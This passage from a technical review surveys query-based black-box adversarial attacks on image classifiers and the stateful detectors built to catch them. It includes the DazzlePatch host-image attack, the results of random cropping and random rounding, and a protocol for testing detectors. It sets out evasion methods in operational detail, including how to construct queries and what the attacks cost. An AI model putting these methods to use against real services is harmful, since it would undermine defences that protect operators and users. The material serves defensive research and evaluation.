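| SurFree, CIFAR-10 | any wrong label | 167 | 45.2 | 4 |
| SurFree, face portraits | any wrong label | 191 | 18.2 | 10 |
| Square, ImageNet | any wrong label | 346 | 17.8 | 19 |
| HopSkipJump, CIFAR-10 | particular label | 1,246 | 19.3 | 65 |
| HopSkipJump, ImageNet | particular label | 13,237 | 17.7 | 748 |
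| NES, handwritten digits | particular label | 49,570 | 20.3 | 2,442 |

The median is about 115 days, and nine of the 24 combinations would take less than six weeks. An attacker who only wants a wrong label would choose one of the faster methods, so an average over all of them is a poor guide to how long that attacker would have to wait. The estimate is more reassuring when the attacker needs a particular label on a large photograph.

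The times in the table are slight underestimates, because the query that triggers the rejection does not give the attacker a useful answer. As with Blacklight, the attacker could work on several images at once, but extra accounts would not shorten the wait for any one image.

QPA waits for more than 15 related queries before reacting, so that it can distinguish attacks from chance groupings. This delay lets the attacker move faster, so a targeted HopSkipJump attack on CIFAR-10 that needed 1,092 resets against Blacklight would need only about 65 against QPA.

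## Hiding the target image inside other images (2026)

The original tests of GWAD and QPA nearly all used ℓ2 versions of the attacks. In June 2026, Ali and colleagues presented tests with the ℓ∞ limit instead. The ordinary Square attack beat GWAD almost every time and QPA on a third of images. AdvQDet withstood the attack, so they built DazzlePatch, a new attack that places the middle of the target image inside a different photograph for each query.

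### The Square attack under the ℓ∞ norm

Under an ℓ∞ budget, Square can change every pixel value by the full ε at once, and it uses this to start by covering the image with faint vertical stripes, one pixel wide. Andriushchenko and colleagues explain that many neural networks are unusually sensitive to such stripes. On an undefended ImageNet classifier, the median successful attack took 11 queries with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and 170 with an ℓ2 budget of 5. On another classifier, the median was one query, so the stripes alone often succeeded.

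Ali and colleagues ran Square against GWAD on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with up to 8,000 queries per image. They filled GWAD's histogram before each attack began so it could detect the attack from the first query. They also tried a shorter histogram, which reacts faster.

| Histogram length | ε | Success rate | Queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.01 | 63.8% | 8.7% |
| 256 | 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.7% |
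| 16 | 0.01 | 59.0% | 42.4% |
| 16 | 0.05 | 99.5% | 36.3% |

The paper's text gives 99.4 percent for the second row, a difference that changes nothing.

At ε = 0.05, the attack is probably too short for GWAD to detect. *AdvQDet* reports that it takes 17 queries on average when there is no detector. If harmless images had already filled GWAD's histogram, 17 queries would replace only a small part of the histogram's 256 values.

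Attack length can't explain the result at 0.01, where the attacks that failed presumably used all 8,000 queries. GWAD looks for the angles that arise when an attacker adds independent random noise to an image. But in this test, Square's first squares each covered 80 percent of the image, so successive squares overlapped heavily, and the angle between two changes depended on how they overlapped. GWAD's network had not been trained on this pattern. GWAD did better when Square changed several squares at once. Square with OARS does this, which may be why it had rarely succeeded in GWAD's original tests.

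At ε = 0.01, the attack succeeded on 63.8 percent of the images, and on 63.7 percent it also met the ℓ2 limit that Park and colleagues had set, so GWAD failed even within its designers' own limit. At ε = 0.05, the attack succeeded on nearly every image, but only 14.9 percent yielded an adversarial example within the ℓ2 limit, so most of those successes involved larger changes than GWAD's designers had considered.

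To test QPA, Ali and colleagues used 200 ImageNet photographs and up to 700 queries per run. The standard Square attack with ε = 0.05 succeeded on 32.5 percent of the images, although QPA flagged 98.1 percent of the queries. If each run used all 700, about 13 queries per run went unflagged, which was enough for those successes. That is roughly how many queries QPA receives before it reacts.

Ali and colleagues contrast this with ℓ2 Square, which succeeded on only 1 percent of images with budgets of 0.5 and 1.0. The contrast overstates the effect of the norm, because those budgets are far smaller than 19.4, the ℓ2 distance that corresponds to 0.05 per value. The medians of 11 and 170 queries give a fairer comparison, though the ℓ2 budget there was still only about a quarter of 19.4.

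Changing 150 squares at once raised Square's success rate against QPA to 59.5 percent in one run. The share of flagged queries fell to 17 percent, probably because so many scattered squares change most of an image's hashes and QPA no longer groups the queries together. After four random restarts, the success rate was 67.5 percent.

QPA resets daily, so four restarts take four days. *Query Provenance Analysis* had estimated 333 days for an attacker who stops at each rejection.

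### How DazzlePatch builds a query

Changing more squares at a time hardly helped the Square attack against AdvQDet, which still flagged 99.71 percent of queries when the attack changed 170 squares at once. AdvQDet's CLIP encoder is largely insensitive to small pixel changes, so an attacker has to change what the picture appears to show.

An attack can hide the target image inside other images because the perturbation budget applies only to the finished image. Query blinding also used this freedom, but DazzlePatch goes further and replaces about half of the picture.

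Suppose the target is a photograph of a dog, 224 pixels wide and high. The attacker keeps a central patch of 160 × 160 pixels and discards the 32-pixel border around it. For each query, they take a new photograph, called the host, and paste the patch into the middle of it. If x is the target, δ the change the attacker is developing, h the host, and m a mask that is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside, the query is

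q = m · (x + δ) + (1 − m) · h.

The attacker then runs Square on the patch alone. At each step, the attacker proposes a new δ, sends the composite image and uses the returned scores to decide whether to keep the change. Each query in a run uses a different host.

Changing the host also changes the scores, so a proposed δ might look good only because of the picture around it. Against AdvQDet, the attacker therefore tests each δ in three different hosts and adds up the results:

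L(δ) = ℓ(q₁) + ℓ(q₂) + ℓ(q₃),

where ℓ measures how strongly the classifier still favors the correct label. This is a small-scale version of expectation over transformation, a standard method for finding changes that work under many conditions. It triples the cost of each step, so 700 queries are enough to test only about 233 proposals.

An ordinary attack stops at the first wrong label. DazzlePatch continues, because a wrong label for the dog's face surrounded by snow does not guarantee a wrong label for the original photograph. The attacker keeps raising the classifier's confidence in the wrong class until the queries run out. They then put the original border back, which gives

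x_adv = x + m · δ.

This image is within the ℓ∞ budget, since the border is unchanged and no value in the patch has moved by more than ε. But the restored border may contain the dog's legs and tail, which may bring back the correct label. The extra confidence helps guard against that. When Ali and colleagues ran the attack on the same 200 photographs with the same random seed but without the confidence phase, its success rate against AdvQDet fell from 21 to 13.5 percent.

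A larger patch makes the wrong label more likely to survive when the border returns, because less of the picture changes, but it also makes the composites more alike. The supplement to Ali and colleagues' paper reports that AdvQDet flagged about 41 percent of queries in the first run with a 160-pixel patch and 66 percent in the first run with a 170-pixel patch. The patch always stays in the middle because moving it at random would make the scores harder to compare. Random cropping works as a countermeasure for a similar reason.

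### Why the border has to be a photograph

The border must contain meaningful image content. When Ali and colleagues filled it with random noise, AdvQDet flagged 99.57 percent of the queries and the attack succeeded on 5 percent of images, about the same as standard Square. They found that the encoder largely ignores patterns such as noise and checkerboards and bases its comparison on the central patch.

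The encoder's training makes this plausible. CLIP learned from captions that would mention a snowplow at the edge of a picture but not a frame of random dots, and AdvQDet's additional training used adversarial noise. Both stages push the encoder to ignore a noisy border but not a real scene.

The quality of the host photographs also matters. In a run of 900 queries, AdvQDet flagged 44.6 percent when the hosts came from Open Images, a large public collection, and 97.3 percent when they were enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures. A 32-pixel border around a 224-pixel image shows less than five pixels from each edge of a CIFAR-10 picture, enlarged sevenfold, so little is visible except smears of color.

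The main tests used 993 Open Images pictures labeled "snowmobile" or "snowplow" as hosts. Ali and colleagues chose similar scenes to give the detector a better chance of matching the composites. An attacker who used the whole collection might do better.

### Results against QPA

QPA detected far fewer of DazzlePatch's queries than those of plain Square with 150 squares, but DazzlePatch's success rate was no higher. The successes in the table are cumulative from row to row, and the budget grows as the attack goes on.

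| Runs so far | ε | Square, success | Square, flagged | DazzlePatch, success | DazzlePatch, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 59.5% | 17.2% | 34.5% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 67.5% | 20.1% | 54.5% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 0.07 | 88.0% | 15.4% | 77.0% | 2.9% |
| 15 | 0.09 | 96.0% | 10.7% | 87.5% | 2.6% |

Which attack is better depends on what happens after a rejection. QPA only rejects queries, so an attacker loses nothing by triggering it and would choose Square. If the operator also banned the account after each rejection, one run would use up about 120 accounts per image with Square and 18 with DazzlePatch. Dividing by the first-run success rates gives roughly 200 accounts per adversarial example for Square and 53 for DazzlePatch.

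### Results against AdvQDet

Against AdvQDet, DazzlePatch did better at every stage. Here Square changed 170 squares at a time.

| Runs so far | ε | Square, success | Square, flagged | DazzlePatch, success | DazzlePatch, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 14.0% | 99.7% | 21.0% | 40.6% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 23.0% | 99.7% | 34.5% | 42.7% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 24.5% | 99.7% | 39.0% | 54.7% |
| 16 | 0.07 | 31.0% | 99.7% | 54.0% | 53.8% |
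| 22 | 0.09 | 49.0% | 99.7% | 75.5% | 53.0% |

The last figure, 75.5 percent, counts every image on which any of the 22 runs succeeded, but the later runs could change pixel values by almost twice as much as the first ten. Of the 151 successes, 78 came at ε = 0.05, 30 at 0.07 and 43 at 0.09. The AdvQDet paper had reported that no attack succeeded at 0.05, so only the 78 successes at that budget contradict it. They amount to 39 percent of the images, and 42 of them came in the first run, before any restart.

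The designers' result that AdvQDet stops OARS still holds, but their broader conclusion that it resists attackers who know how it works was wrong.

Some of the 39 percent has little to do with evading detection. Plain Square reached 24.5 percent in ten runs with about two answers per run, because each restart draws new random stripes and some of them fool the classifier immediately. A detector that looks for repeated queries can't stop an attack that succeeds on its first query. Standard Square, with one square at a time, also succeeded on 4.5 percent of images, always on its first query, and Ali and colleagues attribute those cases to the classifier rather than AdvQDet. Their classifier was a ResNet-50, whereas *AdvQDet* used the deeper ResNet-152 for ImageNet, so a few images may have been easier to attack than in the original tests.

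Restarts soon brought diminishing returns. The first run defeated 42 images, the next four added 27 and the five after that added only nine. If every run had an independent 21 percent chance on every image, ten runs would have defeated about 90 percent of them. Each run on an image presumably uses all 700 queries, because the attack keeps raising its confidence to the end. On that assumption, the first run used about 3,300 queries per adversarial example, and runs six to ten used about 49,000. At the 2019 price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries, this is about $5 and $74 per example. An attacker would give up early on the difficult pictures if any mislabelled picture would do, but might have to keep trying if they needed a particular one.

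### What the attacker needs from the service

These results assume that the service returns scores. For services that return only labels, Ali and colleagues suggest running a label-only attack on the patch, but they did not test this. It would probably be harder, because the confidence phase relies on seeing the wrong class's score rise after the label has changed. With labels alone, the attacker would have to estimate the safety margin some other way, for example by counting how many different hosts still produce the wrong label.

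Restarts also assume an empty query store. QPA empties its store daily, but Ali and colleagues point out that AdvQDet has no published reset schedule. Its encodings are small enough that an operator could keep them for months, in which case nine restarts might take years. However, the attacker might not have to wait, because AdvQDet still misses more than half of the queries at the end of a single run, when its store already holds hundreds of composites with nearly the same patch. An attacker with enough new host images could perhaps continue without a reset, though more and more queries would match as the store grew. Ten runs without repeating a host would need 7,000 images, and Open Images contains about nine million.

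Ali and colleagues make a third assumption, that the attack learns only from queries the detector did not flag. With QPA, the attacker can tell which queries were flagged because QPA openly rejects them. AdvQDet instead returns a stored prediction with no sign that the query was flagged. The paper does not explain how the attacker tells a stored prediction from a real answer, and the pseudocode in the supplement has no step for flagged queries.

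The attacker could plausibly recognize stored answers just by keeping a list of past answers and checking for repeats. Two different composites almost never get exactly the same scores, so a set of scores that matches an earlier one to the last digit probably came from the store. The operator could disrupt this by adding a little noise to the stored scores, and the method would not work if the service returned only labels.

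Square may also work without knowing which queries were flagged. It keeps a change only if the score beats the best so far, and a repeated old answer cannot beat a best score that already includes it. The attack would therefore discard most flagged queries automatically and lose only time. The version used against AdvQDet is more vulnerable because it adds up three answers. Good answers from different earlier steps could add up to a total that no single δ had produced, and the attacker would keep a useless change. A test that gave the attacker only what AdvQDet really returns would show how much this matters.

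AdvQDet's stored answers could even help the attacker at the end of the attack. If AdvQDet matches the finished image to one of the last composites, it returns that composite's prediction, which is probably the wrong label the attacker has been working towards.

### False alarms on traffic signs

The AdvQDet paper did not measure a false positive rate, so Ali and colleagues measured one. They counted a match as a false positive only when the stored image belonged to a different class. This definition is stricter than usual and isolates the harmful cases, because AdvQDet then returns the prediction for the wrong class.

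The main test used German traffic signs. AdvQDet uses the 0.95 threshold for this dataset, so the right-hand column is the fair one.

| Sign | False positives at 0.90 | False positives at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 20 | 100% | 33.3% |
| Speed limit 30 | 90.7% | 31.8% |
| Speed limit 80 | 99.5% | 72.6% |
| Bump ahead | 76.7% | 40.0% |
| Pedestrians | 40.0% | 13.3% |
| Turn right ahead | 68.1% | 6.7% |
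| Stop | 16.4% | 0.5% |

The pattern makes sense because a stop sign has a distinctive shape, while speed limit signs are all red circles that differ by a digit. At the recommended threshold, almost three in four pictures of an 80 sign matched a different sign. A car that sent such a picture could receive the label of a sign that another car had photographed earlier. An operator could reject the queries instead, which would at least signal to the car that it had no answer, but would also help attackers.

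Other images caused similar problems at a threshold of 0.90. Among photographs of basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, 97.5 percent matched a picture of a harmless condition. On ImageNet, where 0.90 is AdvQDet's normal setting, the supplement to Ali and colleagues' paper reports 58 percent for great white sharks, 30 percent for grey whales and only 6 percent for lemons. The ImageNet figures come from selected classes with 50 pictures each, so they do not give an overall rate.

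Ali and colleagues suggest that retraining part of the encoder on the images in question might reduce false alarms. Raising the threshold would also reduce them, as the table shows, but it would let more of DazzlePatch's composites through. Stopping query attacks requires an encoder that ignores small differences in the middle of a picture, but such an encoder can't tell an 80 sign from a 60 sign.

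### A protocol for testing detectors

Ali and colleagues recommend five tests for any new stateful detector:

- **False positives.** AdvQDet's original tests left these out, which hid its main weakness.
- **The ℓ∞ norm.** Good results under ℓ2 may not carry over to it.
- **Random restarts.** These show whether the operator can afford to clear the store.
- **Several realistic budgets.** Results at a single ε can hide how quickly protection fades as the budget grows.
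- **An adaptive attack designed to get past the detector.** OARS no longer serves this purpose.

The restart test would be easier to interpret with a baseline. Twenty-two runs give an attacker at least 22 first guesses, which would succeed on some images regardless of the detector. Reporting how many images can be successfully attacked with first guesses alone, using the same number of restarts and the same budgets, would separate the classifier's weakness from the detector's. Running every restart at a fixed budget would also make the results clearer, because the success rate at 0.09 would not depend on how many runs had already been made at 0.05.

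The adaptive attack is the hardest item to standardize. Ali and colleagues offer DazzlePatch as a benchmark, but it targets detectors that compare whole images. A detector that compared parts of images might match the same dog's face across 700 snowy landscapes and pass easily, but its designers would still have to find out how an attacker could evade it.

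## Adding secret randomness to the detector (2026)

DazzlePatch gets past AdvQDet because each new host photograph makes the same central patch look like part of a different picture. Ali and colleagues tried to counter this by cropping every query at random, so the attacker can't know how much of the host will remain. Lee, Fang and Chang also used hidden randomness in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. Their detector rounds some pixel values at random when it compares images, then checks whether the classifier's scores drift over a series of similar queries.

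### Cropping away the border

Random resized cropping cuts a piece of random size and position out of an image and enlarges it to the original dimensions. Ali and colleagues do not give the crop size they used with AdvQDet. The earlier paper *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2025), which studied cropping without a detector, set a minimum crop size of 80 percent of the image. If that means 80 percent of the area, the smallest crop from a 224-pixel image is about 200 pixels wide. DazzlePatch's 160-pixel patch takes up 51 percent of the full image but 64 percent of such a crop. AdvQDet's encoder should be more likely to treat two queries as the same picture when less of the host image is left.

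Cropping also makes the scores less reliable. Each crop shifts and stretches the pixels differently, so a change may score well only because of the crop it happened to get, and the attacker may keep it by mistake.

The table shows DazzlePatch's cumulative success on the same 200 ImageNet photographs with and without cropping.

| Runs so far | ε | Success, no cropping | Success, cropping | Flagged, cropping |
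|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 21.0% | 11.0% | 55.9% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 34.5% | 20.0% | 58.3% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 39.0% | 21.5% | 69.0% |
| 16 | 0.07 | 54.0% | 35.0% | 68.0% |
| 22 | 0.09 | 75.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% |

In the first run, cropping raised the share of flagged queries from 40.6 to 55.9 percent. That reduced the attacker's unflagged queries by a quarter, from about 416 to 309 out of 700. But the attack's success rate fell by almost half, so the less reliable scores probably account for some of the improvement.

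Against AdvQDet with cropping, DazzlePatch did about as well as the plain Square attack had done without cropping (14 percent after one run and 49 percent after 22). Cropping therefore seems to cancel most of the benefit of hiding the target. But Ali and colleagues did not test plain Square against the cropped version, where it might be the better attack.

### A larger attack on the cropped detector

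Ali and colleagues then gave the attacker 5,000 queries and 5,000 host images, and shrank the patch to 130 pixels. The attacker tested each change in 20 hosts instead of three. In a single run at ε = 0.05, the success rate rose from 11 to 17 percent. That is 12 more images out of 200, and the increase could be partly chance.

The smaller patch made more difference to detection. It covers only about a third of the image, so much of the host remains after cropping, and AdvQDet flagged 16.9 percent of the queries. Almost all the extra queries were used for averaging, since 5,000 queries at 20 per change can test only 250 changes, barely more than the 233 in the original attack.

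At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the larger attack cost about $44 per adversarial example, compared with about $10 for the smaller attack on the cropped detector and $5 without cropping. The increase is hardly prohibitive. Ali and colleagues report only one run of the larger attack, although ten runs had roughly doubled the success rate of the smaller one.

### Why combine cropping with a detector

Cropping by itself has already failed against attackers with full access to the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) circumvented a defense based on cropping and rescaling by looking for changes that work on average over many random transformations. A black-box attacker can average too, but each extra crop requires another query, which gives a stateful detector another chance to find a match. This is the best argument for combining cropping with stateful detection.

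The randomness is also a reason to want stronger tests. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) warns that poorly chosen test attacks can make a randomized defense look more robust than it is. The combination with AdvQDet has been tested against two versions of one attack, both from the group that proposed the combination.

In the 2025 results, voting over many crops raised the share of ImageNet photographs that survived a 100,000-query Square attack from 9.8 to 27.5 percent, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 61.6 to 59.9 percent. However, using only one crop per prediction made one CIFAR-10 classifier easier to attack, lowering the share of surviving images from 36.1 to 26.4 percent. An unlucky crop can cause a mistake, and an attacker who tries thousands of images needs only one. Ali and colleagues avoided this by voting, but the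 classifier then has to process each query many times.

The paper does not report accuracy on ordinary images or a false positive rate for AdvQDet with cropping. Cropping could increase false positives by removing the background, which often distinguishes photographs of similar objects. AdvQDet already confuses speed limit signs that differ by one digit, and cropping does not make the digits easier to tell apart.

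Cropping also suits some detectors better than others. AdvQDet's encoder was trained to match randomly altered copies of a picture, but Blacklight hashes exact runs of pixel values, and a crop would change nearly all of those runs, so an operator using Blacklight would have to fingerprint the full image and crop only the copy sent to the classifier.

### Random rounding

The detector that Lee and colleagues designed starts from Blacklight's method of sorting pixel values into bins and comparing windows of neighbouring values. They made two main changes to the sorting. The bins are 80 brightness steps wide instead of 50, and the detector sometimes moves a value up a bin at random:

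Q(x) = ⌊((x + s) mod N) / q⌋ + B

Here x is a pixel value, N is the largest possible value, q is the bin width and s is a secret salt. B is usually 0, but equals 1 with probability

(1/w) · (x mod q)/q,

where w is the window length.

For example, without the salt, a CIFAR-10 pixel with a value of 120 falls in bin 1 when q = 80, halfway to bin 2. With w = 20, it has a 1/20 × 1/2 = 2.5 percent chance of going into bin 2 instead. A value of 82 is near the bottom of bin 1, so its chance is close to zero.

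Dividing by w keeps the randomness per window about the same for any window length. On average, about 60 percent of windows contain no randomly raised value, so two identical images would match in only about 37 percent of their windows. However, the detector checks each window against all earlier ones, so later copies have more chances to match.

The salt may add little unpredictability. In the paper, it is a random number between 0 and 1, which would shift the bins by less than one brightness step if pixel values run from 0 to 255. Either the salt applies to values on another scale, or random rounding supplies nearly all the unpredictability.

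For each query, the detector selects 45 windows on CIFAR-10 or 75 on ImageNet. It treats the query as suspicious if more than 33 windows match earlier ones on CIFAR-10, or more than seven on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 threshold is probably high because wide bins reduce an image to about four brightness levels, which makes unrelated pictures match more often. The detector then adds the suspicious query to a group of similar queries. Once a group contains 15 queries, the detector runs the score test.

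### Testing the order of the scores

A series of similar queries may come from an attacker or from a security camera. Lee and colleagues distinguish the two by how the scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query partly on the basis of earlier answers, so the score for the original class tends to drift downwards. Scores for camera stills also vary as cars or people pass, but they expect each score to be largely independent of the last.

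The detector takes the class predicted for the first query in a group and lists the probability that the classifier gave this class for every query in the group. It can do this even if the service shows users only labels. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test of whether values in a series are correlated with earlier ones:

Q = n(n + 2) · Σ ρₖ²/(n − k), summed over k from 1 to h.

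Here n is the number of scores, and ρₖ is the correlation between scores that are k places apart. The test calculates the probability of getting a Q at least this large if the scores were in random order. The detector reports an attack if this probability, the p-value, is below 0.025.

Suppose an attack lowers the score for "dog" from 0.95 to 0.25 over 15 queries, by 0.05 each time. The correlation between neighbouring scores is 0.8. If the detector compares only neighbours (h = 1), Q = 15 × 17 × 0.64/14 ≈ 11.7 and the p-value is about 0.0006, so it reports an attack. If the same 15 scores arrived in random order, it would report an attack only about one time in 40. To count as evidence of an attack, the correlation has to be above about 0.53 in a group of 15 scores, but only 0.31 in a group of 50.

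The score test allows Lee and colleagues to use wider bins. Wider bins would make Blacklight reject more camera stills. In Lee and colleagues' design, the similarity check can group the stills without harming the user, because the score test should then clear them. The limit on detection that Hooda and colleagues derived does not cover this design, because the order of the scores provides evidence beyond similarity.

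### Results on attacks and camera stills

Lee and colleagues tested the full detector on the streams that had caused Blacklight so many false alarms, which mixed ordinary images, camera stills and attack queries. The five attacks were Boundary, HopSkipJump, HopSkipJump with frequency mixup, Square, and SimBA, which changes an image along one random direction at a time. The table gives averages over all five.

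| Detector | CIFAR-10, attack queries flagged | CIFAR-10, harmless queries flagged | ImageNet, attack queries flagged | ImageNet, harmless queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, narrower bins | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Two-phase detector | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

The paper's summary gives 6 percent as the maximum false positive rate, but that figure is the ImageNet average, and the rate in the Boundary test was 9 percent. Lee and colleagues attribute the false positives to images with overlapping backgrounds. At a million harmless queries a day, a 6 percent rate would mean 60,000 false alarms, though few services would receive such a difficult mixture of images.

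The stills in this stream were in random order, which removes any natural drift in their scores. In a separate test with successive stills, the detector flagged none of 100 sequences on either dataset. It also flagged no sequences of noisy copies of a harmless image. Cameras could still cause false alarms when a scene changes gradually, for example at dusk, because the scores might then drift as they do in an attack.

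An attacker can still get answers when the detection rate is 100 percent. The detector needed about 20 queries on average to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, so the rate apparently includes earlier queries that it identified only afterwards. Late detection is useful for banning an account or investigating an attack, but less useful against Square, which can finish in fewer than 20 queries.

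The detector took roughly two milliseconds per query on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet, without a graphics card, and used at most about 25 megabytes of memory. But it kept at most 51 groups of stored windows, and it drops the groups that have gone longest without a new query. A busy service would need to track many more groups. Otherwise, an attacker could push their own group out of storage by sending batches of other similar images.

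### A much weaker OARS

Lee and colleagues also ran OARS with HopSkipJump and Boundary, using 20 images from each dataset. They tested only the similarity check, without the score test. Neither attack succeeded on any image within 50,000 queries.

This is hard to interpret because, in their tests on CIFAR-10, OARS also failed completely against Blacklight, although it had succeeded on most images in 2023.

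| | Feng and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 1,000 | 20 |
| ImageNet images | 100 | 20 |
| Query limit | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| ℓ2 budget, CIFAR-10 / ImageNet | 2.77 / 19.4 | not stated |
| HopSkipJump success, CIFAR-10 | 86% | 0% |
| Boundary success, CIFAR-10 | 99% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump success, ImageNet | 50% | 35% |
| Boundary success, ImageNet | 38% | 55% |
| HopSkipJump queries, ImageNet | 27,620 | 23,075 |
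| Boundary queries, ImageNet | 4,262 | 41,073 |

The ImageNet success rates are consistent with each other, since 20 images give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Chance can't explain the CIFAR-10 results. The lower query limit alone can't explain them either, because the successful CIFAR-10 attacks in 2023 averaged fewer than 3,000 queries.

A stricter definition of success is more plausible. Lee and colleagues report that, with no defense at all, HopSkipJump needed 20,000 to 24,000 queries and Boundary needed 30,000 to 35,000. They don't say which dataset these figures are for, but Feng and colleagues needed only about 1,000 and 630 queries, respectively, on CIFAR-10. The attacks in the 2026 tests were therefore either much slower or set to find much smaller changes. Lee and colleagues also write in their discussion section that OARS does produce adversarial examples but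 adds too much noise, which fits the zero success rates only if the tests limited the size of the change.

The two groups also seem to have run different versions of OARS. In Feng's version, Boundary adjusts its own steps and has no separate search for a noise level, whereas Lee and colleagues report one. If the published figures are in brightness steps, Lee and colleagues' noise for HopSkipJump against Blacklight has an ℓ2 length of about 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 7.1 on ImageNet. Both fall outside the ranges Feng and colleagues searched, which were 1 to 2 for CIFAR-10 and 1.5 to 5 for ImageNet. Lee and colleagues also describe OARS as finding a noise level and then using it, but don't mention replacing rejected queries. If they left out that step, the attack would have been weaker, but the paper doesn't make clear whether they did.

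The 2026 CIFAR-10 result is the outlier, since OARS also did well against Blacklight in the tests reported in the AdvQDet paper and *Query Provenance Analysis*. Testing a new detector against an attack that Blacklight already stops in the same experiment gives little evidence of whether the new detector is better.

The ImageNet test is more informative, because OARS beat Blacklight on some images but never the new similarity check. But the test used only 20 images, so the true success rate against the new check could be as high as about 14 percent.

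The test also gives little evidence that randomness caused OARS to fail. Lee and colleagues ran a version with ordinary rounding, and OARS failed against that too, so the wider bins probably explain most of the defense's success. Random rounding made OARS settle on noise that was 2 to 11 percent smaller, which Lee and colleagues interpret as misleading the attacker into using too little. An attacker could reduce this effect by sending more trial queries at each noise level.

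### Untested attacks

The paper does not report testing the two-phase detector against the paper's own one-pixel-per-window attack, which partly motivated the new design. If the attacker shifts one value in every block by 80 brightness steps, about a sixth of the windows stay the same. On CIFAR-10, that is seven or eight of the 45 windows, far below the detection threshold of 33. On ImageNet, it is about 12 of 75 before random rounding, which is above the threshold of seven, so the detector might catch the attack. The attacker could then shift two values in each block.

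NES is another omission. In the March 2023 tests, it still worked on CIFAR-10 with noise of about 13 brightness steps. That is more than the eight that Boundary with OARS needed against the new similarity check, so NES might pass it without any search. The score test may not help much either. NES sends its noisy copies in batches, and no copy depends on the answer to another in the same batch. The scores should therefore shift only between batches, and within a batch they should look like those from the harmless noisy copies that the detector correctly cleared.

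An attacker could also deliberately weaken the correlation. Lee and colleagues chose the p-value threshold using the Square attack, and it leaves little margin for weaker correlations. In groups of 15 queries, a threshold of 0.025 caught every Square sequence, but 0.01 caught only 52 percent. Many of these sequences were therefore close to evading detection, and adding a few queries with unrelated scores might be enough for them to do so.

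Hiding the target in host images would test both parts of the detector. The similarity check might catch DazzlePatch because the check compares pieces of images and the patch fills half of every query. Lee and colleagues had considered an attacker who keeps one region and changes the background. But the score test might miss the attack, because each new host would also change the score at random. If the hosts caused as much variation as the attack's progress, the correlation of 0.8 in the earlier example would fall to 0.4, too low for the test to detect an attack from 15 queries.

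As of early December 2026, no one appears to have independently tested either repair. The attack by Liu and colleagues, published in January, would be a useful test of the two-phase detector because, with a generous perturbation budget, it could often finish before the detector had collected the 15 similar queries it needs.
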